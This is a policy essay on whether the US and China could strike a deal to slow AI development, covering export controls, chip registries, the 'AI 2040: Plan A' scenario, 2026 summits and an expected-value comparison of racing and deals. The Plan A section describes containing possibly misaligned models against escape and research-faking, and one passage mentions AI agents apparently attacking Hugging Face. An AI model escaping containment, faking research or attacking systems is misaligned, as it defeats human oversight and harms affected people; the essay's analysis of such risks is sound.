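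Whether a stronger American position makes a deal more likely therefore depends on which country is reluctant. Marsh thinks it could help if the United States wanted a deal much more than China did. If China was already eager for a deal because it expected to lose the race, a larger American lead would mainly make the United States less interested in one.

China could also improve its fallback by building more chips, stealing more models or preparing to attack American data centres. If both countries spend the race improving their positions, they may end up with much the same bargaining power as before and more weapons. A Lawfare essay written after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest is, because cooperation could help both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. On that view, Washington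 would gain more from talks if its lead were shrinking, but that is when advocates of bargaining from strength would want it to race harder.

### Are export controls useful leverage?

Export controls are the clearest test of this argument, and people at the AI Futures Project disagree about them. Controls on chips slow China down and give Washington something to offer in talks. According to Marsh, they also encourage smuggling, which makes a deal harder to verify, and push China to build its own supply chain, which makes later controls less effective.

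Both side effects are visible in 2026. A large share of China's compute is smuggled, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. The offer to relax controls may also be losing value. Epoch AI notes that when Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

China still wants the best American chips. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, which it used through cloud services. They calculate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. The difference arises because China also gets computing power through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front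 companies, and cloud services. Closing these channels would strengthen Washington's bargaining position, but it would also take away chips that Chinese companies now use legally and that American suppliers can keep records of.

Controls on the machines that make chips may provide more lasting leverage. Marsh finds them somewhat more promising because they delay China's independence in chipmaking, although they might strengthen its equipment industry in the long run. Analysts cited by UDN think China would need at least ten years to match the most advanced of these machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, however, told investors that limited production capacity would hold back Chinese chips until 2028 but would probably be much less of a constraint in five years.

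Marsh would consider pairing controls on equipment with looser controls on chips that can prove their location. China would get more compute, but inspectors would know where more of it was. Fist and colleagues want much tighter limits on sales to China, but also support a law requiring chips to report their location. That requirement could help enforce controls during a race and a deal afterwards. Beijing would have to believe the chips reported only their location, and Chinese officials have already raised security concerns about Nvidia's products.

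### When the leader accepts inspection

A late deal would not necessarily favour the leader. In another of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, an American company develops an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody has stolen the system. China fears that American AI will improve itself to far beyond human ability and threatens war unless development stops. To avoid a possible nuclear war, Washington agrees to let China verify that American AI is advancing slowly. China has so little compute that inspectors mostly monitor the United States. In return for its restraint, China might get older AI models or a share of America's economic growth.

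The threat of war gives the weaker country more bargaining power than a comparison of their chips would suggest. If Beijing sincerely believed that losing the race would leave it defenceless, Washington might not want to test whether the threat was real. A deal that concentrated the chips in American data centres would also be easier to verify than one that required inspectors to search all of China, because most of those data centres are known.

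Such a one-sided deal probably wouldn't last long without changes. If it held American models at their current level while China continued to develop its own, China might catch up in about eight months, the current estimate of its lag. Washington would then demand the right to inspect Chinese data centres too. China would also have to convince the United States that it had no hidden project, and smuggling would make that difficult. The deal could prevent an immediate war, but the two governments would need to use the months it gained to negotiate mutual limits.

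American leaders might reject inspection even then. Accepting it under threat could encourage Beijing to make other demands, and the president would have to explain to voters why Chinese inspectors were in American data centres while few Americans were in Chinese ones. Offering some inspection before China threatened war might be easier politically, since Washington could present it as part of an exchange.

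### Contain and verify

Adler (2025), a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues in *Contain and verify* that winning the race wouldn't be enough to make the United States safe, because a less advanced Chinese AI could still be dangerous. If that AI could disrupt American control of nuclear weapons even a small percentage of the time, the United States would be at risk despite having an AI that was better at disrupting China's. After winning, Washington would therefore still want China never to reach certain capabilities, and Beijing would want the same of Washington.

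The United States would also need proof that China had stopped trying. Adler thinks researchers have badly neglected ways to confirm that a country is not building AGI. Adler also thinks China might give up only if the United States had "a truly dominant lead", which is far from certain. One reader replied that they couldn't think of any reason China would yield. Adler suggested that both countries could instead agree to build powerful AI only through an international collaboration.

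Adler would use American strength to get an agreement, as would Fist and colleagues, but they would ask different things of China. A modest lead might be enough to persuade Beijing to accept limits that also applied to the United States. Getting China to stop while American development continued would require a far greater lead, because China would have to trust a stronger rival permanently. Either agreement would need much the same verification as an early deal.

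Washington would also have to decide when it was strong enough to negotiate. According to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, none of the people asked in Washington had a clear idea of how large a lead would be enough. A president with a one-year lead might expect better terms with a two-year lead and keep racing, then find that China had caught up or that superintelligence was already close.

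### Which preparations keep a deal possible?

A chip registry is the most urgent preparation because missing records are hard to reconstruct later. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without China's help, using intelligence to locate foreign chips and its powers under the Defense Production Act to ask American companies about theirs. The two governments could later compare their registries. The registries would also need to cover chips in other countries, since both American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute abroad.

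Governments could also prepare to convert data centres so that they run only approved models and cannot train new ones. Marsh proposes public funding for the equipment, trials in small American data centres, and an agency with a few thousand installers and auditors. He expects AI companies to lobby hard against any deal that made them switch off their chips, and a tested conversion kit would give them less reason to oppose one.

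Verification equipment should be tested by people trying to defeat it. Fist and colleagues suggest a competition in which teams run small data centres under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. They also propose building a full data centre whose activities inspectors could verify. Scher and Thiergart add that secure chip processors and computing facilities that both countries trust would take years to develop, so work on them has to start early.

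Some preparations for racing could make a later deal harder. Practising sabotage might help the United States gain a lead, but Marsh worries that it could provoke China into hardening its data centres or attacking first. Stronger security at AI companies is harder to judge. It would make theft less likely, and Scher and Thiergart say work on protecting model weights should start early, but Marsh fears it could also hide an intelligence explosion. Companies could reduce that risk by reporting more about their progress as they tightened security.

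A registry and a conversion programme would cost little compared with the chips they covered, and Washington could begin both while still racing. Beijing might suspect that the registry was really meant to enforce export controls, and it could help with that. American officials would be more likely to overcome that suspicion if they used the dialogue that opened in September 2026 to invite China to start its own registry at the same time and to agree on what both registries would record.

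## What would an early deal contain, and would both governments accept it?

By late November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. The most detailed account of a deal that would slow it is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the American government makes only good decisions in this scenario, while all other countries pursue their own interests and obstruct the United States when it benefits them. The scenario is therefore a better test of whether China might accept a deal than of whether Washington would offer one.

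### The terms of Plan A

The deal comes in the late 2020s, after several alarming AI releases convince Washington that it can't control events while the race continues. The US president proposes regulating AI jointly with China. Beijing accepts partly because it has similar fears about the technology and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect in the other's territory. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models there, and people everywhere can use them. No model may exceed a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and at the same rate. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory,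 access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they have little say in decisions.

A ceiling alone would leave a gap, because a permitted model might help design a forbidden one. The Consortium, the scenario's name for the countries in the deal, therefore wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research. It also bans some training methods. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on LessWrong, quotes an example set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. The method could be very profitable, but regulators judge a model's safety before its release, and their judgement would be out of date if the model later gained new abilities. A covert project could also copy the method.

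Companies have to publish their research, so the rest of the world soon hears about the result. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American ones want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two leaders, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

The main deterrent to cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, each country builds data centres where the other could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A country that broke the agreement could lose much of its compute, although it could destroy the other side's in return.

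The deal also has to cover economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25% a year and reach about nine times its starting value after ten years. That could restart the arms race even if neither country broke the limits on AI. Plan A confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Growth also makes the deal attractive to voters. In the scenario, every American receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These are among the plan's most speculative figures, and a government that doubted them would see less to gain from signing.

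#### From the pause to superintelligence

The two countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as the greatest human experts. In case these models are misaligned, the plan relies on keeping them in data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out a copy of a model would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. If a model came close to escaping, its operators would be ready to bargain with it as well as fight it. The plan pauses before building a superintelligence because these precautions would not contain one.

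During the pause, huge numbers of these models work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A* mentions roughly ten years of such work, but a pause in the mid-2030s and a handover around 2040 leave only about five years. The first task is to make the models trustworthy enough that they don't fake their research.

In *Introducing Plan A*, people give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons and other powers that could wreck the settlement once they are very confident that the systems are aligned. Elected presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch. An intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, a date chosen mainly to keep the story moving. If the aligned systems advised waiting until 2100, the plan would have people wait.

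### Narrower deals and longer halts

Friedman would start with much smaller commitments. Each government could notify the other of certain activities, admit inspectors to declared civilian data centres, and agree on tests for a few catastrophic capabilities. They could also set up a crisis hotline and promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, and China could get some relief from export controls if it complied. Either government could reverse its concessions or withdraw after a notice period, and a third party would help settle disputes.

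A transparency deal requires little trust and leaves both countries free to keep developing AI. It would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but it might let each government see one coming. That warning could lead to a stronger agreement or frighten the weaker country into sabotage, so the deal would be safer if it included a plan for how the governments would respond.

MIRI, Barnett and Scher's institute, favours the other extreme, an international halt. *AI 2040* includes its own version, Plan S, which is meant to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A contributor from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, suggested another version that would restrict chips heavily while allowing algorithms to improve, and thought it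 could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A does roughly the reverse, letting the stock of chips grow while holding back algorithms.

One reader wanted to go further and restrict what researchers can tell each other, because control of the large data centres would no longer matter if somebody published a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. Chinese officials and researchers would work inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn about any such method and could each use it in secret. Plan A's author also worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers. The first reader accepted that the method would still be very dangerous in government hands, but thought any delay was worth having.

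| | Narrow transparency deal | Plan A | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Secrecy about selected projects and incidents | Capability, training methods and the location of chips | Nearly all development of more powerful AI |
| What each country gives up | Some secrets | Most of its secrecy and much of its freedom to compete | The benefits of more advanced AI, perhaps for decades |
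| How it is meant to end | In a broader deal, or when a country withdraws | In a handover to aligned AI around 2040 | When people judge that they can build superintelligence safely |

### How would a deal end?

A deal can end without anyone intending it to. *Introducing Plan A* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, as a precedent. Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after only a few years.

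Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the deal would have a 37% chance of remaining in good condition for 15 years and a 19% chance of doing so for 25. The annual risk might fall as the two countries got used to inspections, or rise as AI became more valuable. Even so, the calculation shows why Plan A doesn't propose waiting indefinitely, and why a 25-year halt would need much stronger institutions than the plan expects.

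The consequences of a collapse would depend on what each side had built. Under Plan A, both countries would have many more chips than at the start and models nearly as capable as the best human experts, so a new race could be very fast. They would also have better alignment research. If the deal had been a halt instead, they would resume the race with less powerful AI.

Cheating could end the deal if a covert project succeeded, or if the other government discovered it and retaliated. Destroying a rival's most valuable data centres over a few thousand missing chips would be out of proportion, and the rival could do the same in return. The deal would need milder penalties, such as more inspections or a temporary cut in the offender's permitted compute. Otherwise each government might tolerate small violations until they became large ones.

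An agreement can also become unenforceable, even while it remains in force, once dangerous models need so little hardware that nobody can track the hardware. *Introducing Plan A* proposes finishing the alignment work before then. It adds that waiting leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. At some point those risks would outweigh the benefit of more safety research, though nobody can say when.

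The intended ending is also a handoff, like the second exit from the race, but researchers would have had years to study the systems first, and neither country would be about to overtake the other. If the research had failed without anybody noticing, the result could be as bad as an early handoff.

Some people object to this ending even if the research succeeds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Wang, who had helped propose MAIM the year before, found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. His doubt is a reason for caution about any route to superintelligence, including the race.

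Plan A also leaves much of the political settlement until late in the deal. Each country might give its AI systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems would then bargain over their differences. A government that expected this would want its AI to have a strong position by 2040, so it would have a reason to compete for wealth, chips and influence throughout the deal, even while following the rules.

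Barnett and Scher concede that a halt postpones the political settlement further. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, since wiser people could make better decisions about superintelligence. Plan A's author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years. A smaller group of enhanced people might help with alignment or build superintelligence sooner.

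### Does any deal suit both countries?

Friedman's main objection is that the United States would refuse the terms China would want. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the technological frontier. Washington would see those as large concessions to its chief rival. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should have the better technology afterwards.

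Friedman is right that a common danger does not settle how to divide the gains. But even under an equal ceiling on capability, the United States could run several times as many copies of the best permitted model if it kept several times as many chips. The governments could bargain over that ratio, access to American algorithms, and how fast the ceiling rose. Both might accept such terms if each thought the race was dangerous enough. If American leaders thought the danger was small, they would have little reason to give up any of their lead for safety.

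China may also doubt that it needs a deal to avoid losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China is ahead of the United States in batteries, electric cars, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. The essay leaves open whether America's lead in AI, about eight months, will grow, whether it would result in American dominance, and whether Beijing would recognise the danger in time. A confident, rising country might not accept some of the most intrusive inspections in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect.

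One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it didn't understand that a gap of a few months could be fatal. A shrinking lead would give the United States more reason to want a deal, because the country that is falling behind usually has more to gain from one. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time, and Beijing might decide that it could win just as Washington became keen.

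Each government would have trouble at home too. Friedman points out that private companies own American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts can block the president, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its industry more easily but is much less used to independent audits and honest disclosure about military projects. In Friedman's view, Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. Plan A would hand much of the technical assessment to independent evaluators. Their work could help a government understand a model, but it wouldn't give the government legal power to stop the company that built it.

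Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also control parts of the chip supply, and would probably ask for security guarantees or trade benefits in return for their help. Canada and Mongolia might not want to host a superpower's data centres as hostages. *Introducing Plan A* treats most of these countries as dependent on Washington or Beijing. That may be true of their chip industries, but Taiwan would have particular reason to fear a US-China bargain over its most important factories.

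According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually put the chance of the plan happening at between 3% and 15%. The plan could still be useful, because a crisis could change what politicians are willing to do. But someone who works on it also needs to decide what to do in the much more likely case that the two countries don't adopt it.

### How would they settle disputes?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each country could see what the other was doing and destroy the other's compute, but it has no procedure for deciding what the two countries should allow. In its example about continual learning, the result depends on how hard the leaders push, and the general rule is that countries' opinions are weighted by their "bargaining clout".

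International agreements usually try to narrow the scope for such contests. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is meant to produce different results than a test of strength would. Without something similar, every important advance could become a crisis between two nuclear powers. The essay also argues that there is no reason to expect such bargaining to lead to wise decisions about safety, although the Consortium in the scenario repeatedly makes them.

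Plan A's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, because governments and the public would know what companies were building. The essayist responded that the missing procedure would also make the deal harder to adopt, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a definite threat to the national economy in exchange for protection against an uncertain one.

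The essayist thinks any procedure that suited one country would be unacceptable to the other. A mutual veto might be an exception. The existing rules would stay in force until both countries agreed to raise the ceiling or allow a new training method. This would treat the two countries alike and make caution the default. But it could also cause deadlock, because either country might block a useful advance to win concessions on trade. Deadlock would strain the deal, but less suddenly than a threat to bomb data centres would.

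#### Data centres as hostages

Mutually assured compute destruction would work best if both countries had about the same amount to lose. If their economies were the same size, but compute produced 40% of American output and 20% of Chinese output, losing all of it would leave China's economy a third larger than America's. The essayist worries that Beijing might then destroy the compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and that Washington, foreseeing this, would refuse the arrangement. Beijing might also fear that an erratic American president would destroy the compute in a quarrel about something else.

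Evidence is another problem, as it is under MAIM. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a report that experts disagreed about, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Friedman adds that data centres, unlike the hidden submarines that make nuclear deterrence fairly stable, can't survive an attack and then retaliate. In a false alarm, each country could therefore feel pressure to strike before it lost the chance.

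These are good reasons to treat the hostage arrangement as the weakest part of Plan A. The inspections and the ceiling could exist without it. A country that expelled inspectors would still alarm its rival. The rival could then remove its own limits, although it might have lost some time by then.

### Who would hold power under joint control?

A deal that gave two governments control of almost all advanced AI could make it much harder for anyone else to challenge them. Plan A would let inspectors check how companies use their chips by reading the data that passes through the monitored data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could then read almost everything people did with AI, at a time when businesses, engineers and political campaigns would all depend on it. The plan would also ban further advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring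 by running one at home.

To protect some privacy, Plan A lets companies offer a service that keeps no record of users' requests, but it limits the compute for this to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or about one chip for every 80,000 people. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion could run with none. People could have private conversations with fairly simple AI, but most of the economy would run on systems whose records governments could obtain.

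The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, in which fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The author also said Plan A could still work without the ban on open models and with much more private use. That is a substantial concession, though looser rules would make covert work harder to find.

Another reader argued that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and that those governments would always prefer the second. "Always" is too strong, because voters, courts and companies can sometimes stop a government. But the reader did find a gap in the plan. China has a strong reason to punish the United States for secretly training a forbidden model but almost none to punish it for reading Americans' private messages, and Washington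 would have little reason to risk the deal over surveillance in China.

The handover around 2040 could make this permanent. An AI that refused to help with a coup would protect an elected government from its generals, but in a dictatorship the same AI might, depending on its instructions, protect the rulers from a popular revolution. Friedman notes that the Communist Party already sees AI as a way to manage social stability and strengthen the state. A deal that kept both governments safe from each other might therefore make it harder for Chinese citizens to change their government.

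The race has similar dangers, as Plan A says, and could leave one leader or company in control of the whole world, whereas the plan would probably keep at least two centres of power. People who worry about entrenchment could improve the plan by requiring the countries to protect private use and let outside groups monitor the inspectors, but somebody would have to enforce those terms too.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

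A deal to end a race makes most sense if both countries are racing. According to Friedman, the *AI 2040* FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate how important superintelligence could be, but will change its mind as the evidence grows. Friedman thinks this treats disagreement as ignorance. China's leaders might understand the argument and still prefer less capable AI that they control to more capable AI under joint supervision.

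Official Chinese policy supports international work on AI safety but also insists on sovereignty, the right to develop, and technological self-reliance. Friedman thinks the Party considers self-reliance essential to its own survival, to economic growth, and to military strength. China would build its own chips and models for these reasons even if nobody in the leadership expected superintelligence.

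Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent could. This competition in military AI could be dangerous, but a faster command system does not require superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But a country can try to catch up in general AI without planning an intelligence explosion.

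The public evidence therefore shows that China is competing hard in AI, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. Gwern doubted that it was, as did Rendall and colleagues, and nothing the two governments said in the autumn of 2026 contradicts them. But a secret project might not show up in the public evidence, and China's leaders could decide to start one quickly if they thought the Americans were about to build superintelligence.

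If China isn't racing to superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to build it. Beijing would still give up a lot by accepting inspections, because they would expose ordinary companies and military sites. This suggests starting with an agreement that bans only the most extreme projects and needs fewer inspections. Washington would have to decide how much assurance it needed that China wasn't building superintelligence.

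### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In a Chinese assessment of the Beijing meeting, Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, four days before the leaders met. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the wider economic and trade consultations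 as candid, in-depth and constructive.

At the White House on September 24, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In its account of the results, published late the next day, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

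The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement on September 26 called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The different names could cause confusion about what the talks cover. Discussing ordinary AI accidents requires different officials from discussing whether to build systems far beyond human ability, and could lead to a very different agreement.

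#### What would count as an incident?

Experts interviewed by VOA offered possible rules for the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested an alert might follow if an AI agent broke into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about a threat to nuclear command systems.

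Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until nine days after it began, so the US government could hardly have warned anyone before then. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent those nine days wondering whether the United States had attacked it on purpose.

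#### The Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent said the coming summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

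Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). News reports of the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a threshold for alerts.

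The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version would let an AI system choose thousands of targets after a general had approved the operation.

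VOA reported that no written statement from the summit included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. If both countries kept to the agreement, it could make an accidental war less likely. It does not limit the training of more powerful AI, and even this narrow agreement would be hard to check, because an inspector would need to know how the other side's commanders made decisions.

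McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship would allow. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls further, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce is due to expire on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

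### Would Washington agree to slow down?

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. His position is compatible with hotlines and shared testing methods, but a joint ceiling on capability would be the kind of regulation he rejects.

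Bessent sees the agreement on military AI as compatible with keeping American laboratories ahead. He says the agreement has nothing to do with competition, and that the laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Friedman's narrower deal could fit that policy, but Plan A could not, because it would use part of the lead to gain time.

Some American companies are more willing to slow down than their government is. In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The first step can go ahead without an agreement with China, but the third requires both governments.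 Amodei wants the United States to keep a large lead while it seeks an agreement, and Beijing might see that as the containment Friedman describes.

Congress is another possible source of pressure. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her proposal is closer to MIRI's halt than to Plan A. American views on AI clearly range beyond the president's position, though one representative's statement doesn't show that such a law could pass.

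Xi has asked for more safeguards than Trump has, at least in public. But he has avoided the harder questions, such as whether he would let American inspectors into Chinese data centres or accept a ceiling on Chinese models. He gives up little by calling for human control while the United States is ahead and refuses to slow down. Washington could find out how serious he is by proposing that each country inspect one of the other's civilian data centres. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

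## When would racing be better than a deal?

Racing and making a deal are both gambles, so comparing the best outcome of one with the worst outcome of the other would be misleading. One way to account for all the outcomes is to compare the expected value of each option, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### A simple comparison

The numbers in this comparison are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a race can end in four ways, and the American government values each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. One set of probabilities describes a dangerous race, and a second set describes a promising one.

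| How the race ends | Value to Washington | Dangerous race | Promising race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins and people stay in control | 100 | 35% | 80% |
| China wins and people stay in control | 40 | 10% | 8% |
| War | 20 | 15% | 4% |
| People lose control of AI | 0 | 40% | 8% |
| **Expected value of racing** | | **42** | **84** |

A deal can end in three ways. If it holds, it is worth 85, which is less than an American victory because the United States shares power with China, waits longer for the benefits of AI, and still runs some risk that the AI eventually built is misaligned. If one side cheats successfully, the deal is worth 30. If the deal collapses, the race resumes but is worth 10 points less than before, because the United States has lost some of its lead.

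| How the deal ends | Value to Washington | Reliable deal | Shaky deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds | 85 | 60% | 50% |
| One side cheats successfully | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| It collapses and the race resumes | 10 less than racing now | 30% | 30% |

Let *R* be the expected value of racing. Let *H*, *X* and *B* be the values of a deal that holds, a deal that one side cheats on, and a deal that breaks down, and let *h*, *x* and *b* be their probabilities. The deal is better if *hH* + *xX* + *bB* > *R*. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, subtracting *R* from both sides gives:

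*h*(*H* − *R*) > *x*(*R* − *X*) + *b*(*R* − *B*)

The left side is what Washington gains, on average, from the chance that the deal holds, and the right side is what it loses from the chances of cheating and collapse. Combining the two kinds of race with the two kinds of deal gives four comparisons.

| | Racing | Reliable deal | Shaky deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous race | 42 | 64 | 58 |
| Promising race | 84 | 76 | 71 |

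Both the shaky deal and the reliable deal are better than the dangerous race and worse than the promising one. Even a deal that was certain to hold would beat the promising race by only one point. The choice in this example therefore depends more on how dangerous the race is than on how well inspectors can enforce a deal.

Racing is as good as the reliable deal when it is worth about 73, and as good as the shaky deal when it is worth about 65. If some of the American victories in the promising race become losses of control instead, racing stops being the better choice once the chance of losing control reaches 19% if the deal is reliable, or 27% if it is shaky. Two people who agree about everything else, including verification, could therefore recommend opposite policies if one puts that chance at 5% and the other at 50%.

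The comparison also depends on the value assigned to each outcome. Aschenbrenner would probably put a Chinese victory far below 40. That makes racing less attractive if China is likely to win, but it also makes cheating on a deal more damaging. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls American leadership the only realistic path to a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence. On that view, racing is how the United States gets a good agreement, so the expected value of racing should include the chance of signing one later.

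Other people would value an American victory less because of the danger of a coup, which Katzke and Futerman also stress. If a quarter of American victories ended in a coup, and those victories were worth 40 each, the promising race's value would fall from 84 to 72, making it about as good as the reliable deal.

#### The same race seen from Beijing

The Chinese government would value the outcomes differently. If it scored a Chinese victory at 100 and an American one at 40, the race that is worth 84 to Washington would be worth only 41 to Beijing, while even the shaky deal would be worth about 58.

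The assumptions that make the promising race attractive to Washington also give Beijing the most reason to stop it. A 4% chance of war may be too low if China expects to lose four times out of five. If the chance of war rose to 20%, and the chance of an American victory fell by the same amount, racing would be worth 71, slightly less than the reliable deal. The promising race depends on China expecting a tolerable defeat, believing that an attack would fail, or not noticing that it is losing.

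### A simulation that favoured racing

A Monte Carlo simulation posted online in 2024 made a similar comparison and found, to its author's surprise, that racing was better than not racing. Such simulations replace each uncertain number with a range, draw from the ranges many thousands of times and average the results. In this one, extinction had a value of 0, and transformative AI had a value of 1 if an international consortium built it without time pressure and people survived.

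| Who builds transformative AI | Average chance of extinction | Average value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the US drops out | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

Racing had an average value of 0.754, against 0.722 for not racing. The simulation assumed that China was about a year behind, but the United States won only slightly more than half of the races because the first version drew the two countries' completion dates independently from wide ranges. If the United States had always won, racing would have been worth about 0.86, so a firm American lead would have increased racing's advantage.

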